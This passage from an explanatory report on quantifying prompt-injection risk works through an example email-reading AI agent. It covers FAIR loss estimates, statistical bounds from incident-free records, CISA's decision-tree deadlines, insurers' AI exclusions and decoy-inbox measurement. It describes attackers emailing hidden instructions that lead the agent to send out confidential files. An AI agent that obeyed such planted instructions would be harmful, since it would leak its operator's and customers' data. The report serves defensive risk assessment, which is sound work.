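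A prize that nobody wins could be useful evidence too. If OpenAI's $50,000 prize for a biology jailbreak went unclaimed for a year while hundreds of capable people tried to win it, the safeguards would probably be hard to break. But the programme is private and participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has won.

Companies could make their bounty records much more informative by searching their logs after each valid report and publishing whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. If attackers had exploited 4 of OpenAI's 417 rewarded security flaws before researchers reported them, the rate of earlier exploitation would be about 1%. The six rewards in OpenAI's safety programme are too few to give a reliable rate for agents, but even one confirmed case of earlier misuse would be better evidence of harm than the size of the reward.

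## How can risk be estimated when loss data are missing?

A company can estimate its risk from prompt injection without any loss data, but the estimate will be a very wide range. For the company in the example below, the expected loss is between about $140 and $1,800,000 a year. More than half of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how many attacks to expect, which neither severity scores nor bug bounties measure.

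### An agent that reads email

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads all incoming email and can send files in reply. An attacker could email the agent hidden instructions to send out confidential documents. The company knows of no past losses from such an attack, so it has none to average. It can still estimate its expected annual loss by multiplying attempts per year, probability of success and loss per success, as described earlier. For each of these, it writes down a range that it is 90% confident contains the true value.

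Criminals have begun to put injections in phishing emails, but nobody publishes how many reach an ordinary inbox, so the company guesses that it receives between 1 and 1,000 a year. In the injection competition described earlier, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Real attackers usually know less than those participants did, so the company assumes a success rate of 0.05% to 5%. Investigating a leaked price list might cost $10,000, while leaked customer records could lead to lawsuits and cost $1 million.

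| Term | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low | High ÷ low for yearly loss if this term were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails reaching the agent per year | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 670 |
| Probability of success per email | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | 100 | 4,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $140 | $16,000 | $1.8 million | 13,000 | |

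Each middle value is the square root of low × high, which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the three middle values gives an estimated loss of about $16,000 a year, based on roughly one successful attack every six years.

Multiplying the three lows and the three highs would give $5 and $50 million. That range is too wide, because all three terms are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the terms are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Measured in powers of ten, the widths are 3, 2 and 2, so the width of the result is

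*√(3² + 2² + 2²) = 4.1 powers of ten*

or a factor of about 13,000. Attempts contribute 9 of the 17 under the square root. If the company learned the exact number of attempts, the factor would fall to about 670, but it would still be about 4,000 if the company learned the exact success rate instead. Another round of testing the agent would therefore help less than finding out how often people attack it. The true range may be wider still, because attackers probably send more injections where they work well and pay well.

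### The method behind the estimate

This approach follows Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an established method that defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) calls the frequency of attempts "threat event frequency", the probability that an attempt succeeds "susceptibility", and the loss per success "loss magnitude".

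FAIR also splits these terms into parts, which can help when a company has data on only one part. For example, threat event frequency depends on how often attackers make contact and how likely they are to act. The company can count the phishing emails in its spam filter. If it gets 5,000 a year and guesses that one in 100 contains an injection, it can expect about 50 attempts a year. It could later replace that guess with the rate found in a sample of the filtered emails.

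An analyst must also decide whose loss to count, as the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Basics* points out. If the agent leaks customers' medical details, the company may pay for an investigation and a settlement, while the customers suffer harm that no one compensates. An estimate of the company's loss leaves out that harm, so it may be too low for a regulator.

Many organisations use red, amber and green ratings instead. In ISACA's *Case Study*, the security team at Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, found such ratings biased and ambiguous because nobody had defined "high". FAIR also has critics, who object that its results are still guesswork, according to *Modelling cyber risk*, an article about banks. That is true of the email example, where two of the three ranges are almost pure guesses. But a colleague who thinks 1,000 attempts is too many can change that figure and recalculate the risk,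 which a colour rating does not allow.

A bigger problem is that a small chance of an enormous loss can raise the average far above the middle estimate. With the bell curves used above, the average expected loss is about $1 million a year, while the middle estimate is $16,000. If the company instead treats its lows and highs as hard limits and all values between them as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $330,000. The Open Group, which publishes a standard for this kind of analysis, leaves the choice of distribution to the analyst, so two analysts using the same figures from the table could reach averages that differ threefold.

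A company can still use the estimate to make some decisions. Requiring an employee to approve each outgoing file is worthwhile even at the middle estimate if it costs $2,000 a year and prevents most thefts. A $200,000 monitoring system is worth buying only if the company trusts the average, which depends mostly on rare, very large losses that nobody has observed.

### What an empty record proves

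A lack of known incidents also provides information. Suppose successful attacks on a certain kind of agent happen at an average rate of *r* per system-year (one agent running for one year). The probability of seeing none in *n* system-years is *e*^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so with no incidents one can be 95% confident that the rate is below

*3 ÷ n*

If people notice and report only a share *d* of incidents, the record covers in effect only *nd* system-years, and the bound becomes

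*3 ÷ (nd)*

The table applies this to 10,000 system-years without a recorded incident, with a loss of $100,000 per incident.

| Share of incidents noticed and reported | Upper bound on yearly rate per agent | Upper bound on expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | $30 |
| 5% | 0.6% | $600 |
| 1% | 3% | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% | $30,000 |

These bounds can check the company's estimate, whose middle values imply a 16% yearly rate of successful attacks. If 10,000 similar agents had run for a year with no recorded incident, that rate would be plausible only if fewer than about one in 500 incidents were recorded. Otherwise the company should lower its estimate of how often attacks are attempted, how often they succeed, or both.

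The company's own record is much weaker evidence. Two years without an incident give an upper bound of 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 successful attacks a year, even if the company would have noticed every one.

The public record is also hard to use this way because nobody publishes how many agents of each kind are running. The record does contain a few incidents, and even one raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but agents that run on the same model can all be compromised by the same new attack. Observing 10,000 agents for a year without an incident is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies.

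### Why old records lose value

A record with no losses is evidence only about agents that could have caused the loss. Suppose that in 9,500 of the 10,000 system-years the agents could only draft replies, and in the other 500 they could also send files. For stolen files, *n* is then 500, because only agents that could send files could have caused that loss. The upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.6% with full reporting, and from 0.6% to 12% if people report one incident in 20.

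Even those 500 system-years may mislead, because agents that nobody attacked have the same clean record as agents that resisted every attack. If the new power attracts ten times as many attacks and nothing else changes, the bound also rises tenfold.

A company that gives its agent a new power should therefore restart the count for losses that involve that power. It can keep the old record for other losses, such as misleading summaries, as long as the model and attackers' interest in it haven't changed much.

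### Decision trees

A company that has to decide this week may not need a dollar estimate. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the CVSS score with a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback et al., 2019) proposed SSVC to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. According to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, the method rates the risk to a particular organisation, which can define its own questions and deadlines.

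In June 2026, CISA applied this approach to US federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, sets deadlines for fixing flaws according to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

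The directive replaced two earlier ones, BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. CISA (2026) describes it as "harmonizing and improving" them, and Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that it revokes both. These descriptions are compatible because the directive drops the deadlines that BOD 19-02 set by CVSS severity but keeps BOD 22-01's list of known exploited flaws as one of the four questions.

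Prompt injection in general has no CVE number, so it can't be on CISA's list, and the directive doesn't bind private companies. The company can still use the questions for its email agent. Outsiders can reach the agent because anyone can email it. The deadlines in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* then depend on the answers to the other questions.

| Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if not on CISA's list | Deadline if on the list |
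|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a search for signs of a break-in |
| Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a search for signs of a break-in |

An attacker can send the same injection to thousands of companies, so "yes" is the safer answer to whether the attack can be automated. If the agent can send files from only one shared folder, control is partial and the deadline is 14 days. If it can send every file the company has, control looks total and the deadline is three days.

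The answer for control is less clear when attacks rarely work. CERT/CC also counts control as partial if the attacker has only a low random chance of total control, but gives no threshold. A success rate of 0.5% per email seems low enough if the attacker sends one email, but not if they send 1,000. Assessors can therefore disagree, as they do with CVSS, but a reader can see which answer they disagree about and how many days' difference it makes.

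The question about known exploitation doesn't work well for the company, because the answer would stay "no" even if criminals began stealing from email agents every day. The company should instead base its answer on current news and treat the flaw as exploited once it learns of real thefts from similar agents.

Prompt injection also has no patch that removes it. The directive doesn't address flaws without a patch, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But deadlines change with the facts, such as when an agency takes a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The company could make a similar change by letting the agent read email only from known senders. If that counts as ending the agent's public exposure,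 the deadline moves from 14 days to 60, although an attacker could still use a known sender's hijacked account.

The tree's main benefit for ordinary software is that most flaws can wait. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies don't have to comply until 7 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how often the three-day deadline will apply or whether agencies can meet it.

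Practitioners will also have to answer many of the questions themselves. CISA says it publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and impact for every CVE. But in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity, whose company sells a competing service, found such assessments for only 45.8% of CVEs.

### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers price uncertain losses, so their premiums could in principle show how large they think an AI agent's risk is. But in 2026, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from coverage. Carrier Management (2026) describes three standard generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers claims for injury and property damage. They come from ISO, a company that writes policy wording for much of the US industry. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors'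 decisions and professional mistakes.

The ISO exclusions are optional, and in July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November they were spreading through liability policies and most clients hadn't checked their cover.

The company with the email agent may still be covered for stolen files, since that loss would normally come under a cyber policy. The law firm Fenwick notes that such policies could traditionally cover data breaches involving AI. The company might have more trouble getting cover if customers sued over the publication of private details, which can fall under general liability. Verisk's new exclusions for general liability define generative AI as any trained system that can create content such as text or code, according to Independent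 Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and an agent that writes emails fits that definition.

Insurers acknowledge they lack data. Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members' opinions in mid-2025 because the market had no underwriting or claims data on AI. The Geneva Association (2026), the industry's research body, found that generative AI is hard to insure because possible losses are very large and insurers and customers have unequal information. In its survey, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already had serious incidents tended to be more interested in insurance. If an insurer can't tell these companies apart from safer ones, it will charge too little for the average customer it attracts.

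Existing claims mostly concern problems other than model vulnerabilities. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Carrier Management cites a study that found AI lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, but the categories it lists are patents, copyright and personal injury claims such as privacy violations. More lawsuits of these kinds won't necessarily help an insurer price the risk of prompt injection.

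The email example shows why an insurer might refuse to quote a price. A premium has to cover the average loss, which was $330,000 or $1 million depending on the distribution. A customer who judges the price by the $16,000 middle estimate won't pay that much. The insurer could cap its payments to remove the largest losses from the average, but the customer would have no protection against the losses it fears most.

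Shared models make the problem worse. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) reports a reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in a widely used model could cause simultaneous losses across industries. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who use the same email agent. If a prompt injection works on 0.5% of them and each loses $100,000, the insurer pays $5 million. If a new injection works on nearly all of them, the insurer pays close to $1 billion in the same month.

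Some insurers sell AI cover, and others may decide to charge extra for it instead of excluding it. Claims on these policies would be valuable evidence, because insurers usually investigate a loss before paying. If a policy excludes AI losses, a company that knows this has no reason to file a claim, so the loss never enters the insurer's data.

### Ways to get better data

The number of attempts contributes most of the uncertainty, so decoy systems are probably the best place to start. Researchers could create email addresses for invented companies, connect them to agents that hold only fake files, and count the injections that arrive. If one decoy received 12 in three months, the yearly rate for such an inbox would probably be between 25 and 84. If the company used that range instead of 1 to 1,000, the top of its estimated range for yearly loss would be about 750 times the bottom, rather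 than 13,000 times.

A decoy inbox that receives no injections is still informative, because its operator reads every message and *d* is therefore close to 100%. If 100 decoys ran for a year without receiving an injection, the upper bound would be 0.03 attempts per inbox per year, far below the company's lowest guess. But decoys mostly measure mass attacks, because a criminal who researches targets carefully will probably notice that an invented company has no customers.

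Planted credentials, as in the Dragos experiment, measure the number of successful thefts, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. They can also narrow the estimate of *d*. Suppose researchers placed fake keys in the files of many willing companies, thieves used the keys from 40 of them, and only two of those 40 companies had noticed the theft. Then *d* would be about 5% for stolen files, though some of the thefts might not have involved an injection.

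AI providers could narrow the number of attempts for far more companies by publishing how many injections their filters block. The total number sent is

*attempts sent = attempts blocked ÷ share of attempts the filter catches*

If a provider reports blocking 45 injections per customer per year and its filter catches 90% of injections, attackers sent 50 and 5 reached the agent. If the filter catches only half, attackers sent 90 and 45 reached the agent, nine times as many. Providers should therefore publish how well their filters perform in tests along with the number of injections blocked. They should also check a sample of blocked messages, since false alarms would inflate the count.

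None of these methods measures the loss per success well, because an attack on a decoy causes no real loss. Structured expert forecasts could help estimate it. Investigators, lawyers and claims staff would each give a range for the cost of a specific leak, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. To test the experts' accuracy, the organisers could also ask them about past breaches with known costs. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true cost only half the time, the organisers should widen that expert's ranges or give them less weight. This would improve on a single opinion survey, though past breaches may be a poor guide to agents that can leak thousands of files before anyone notices.

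The company can narrow its estimate of the loss by listing the files its agent can send. If it then moves customer records out of the agent's reach, and this lowers the highest plausible loss from $1 million to $50,000, the middle estimate of its yearly loss drops from $16,000 to about $3,500.
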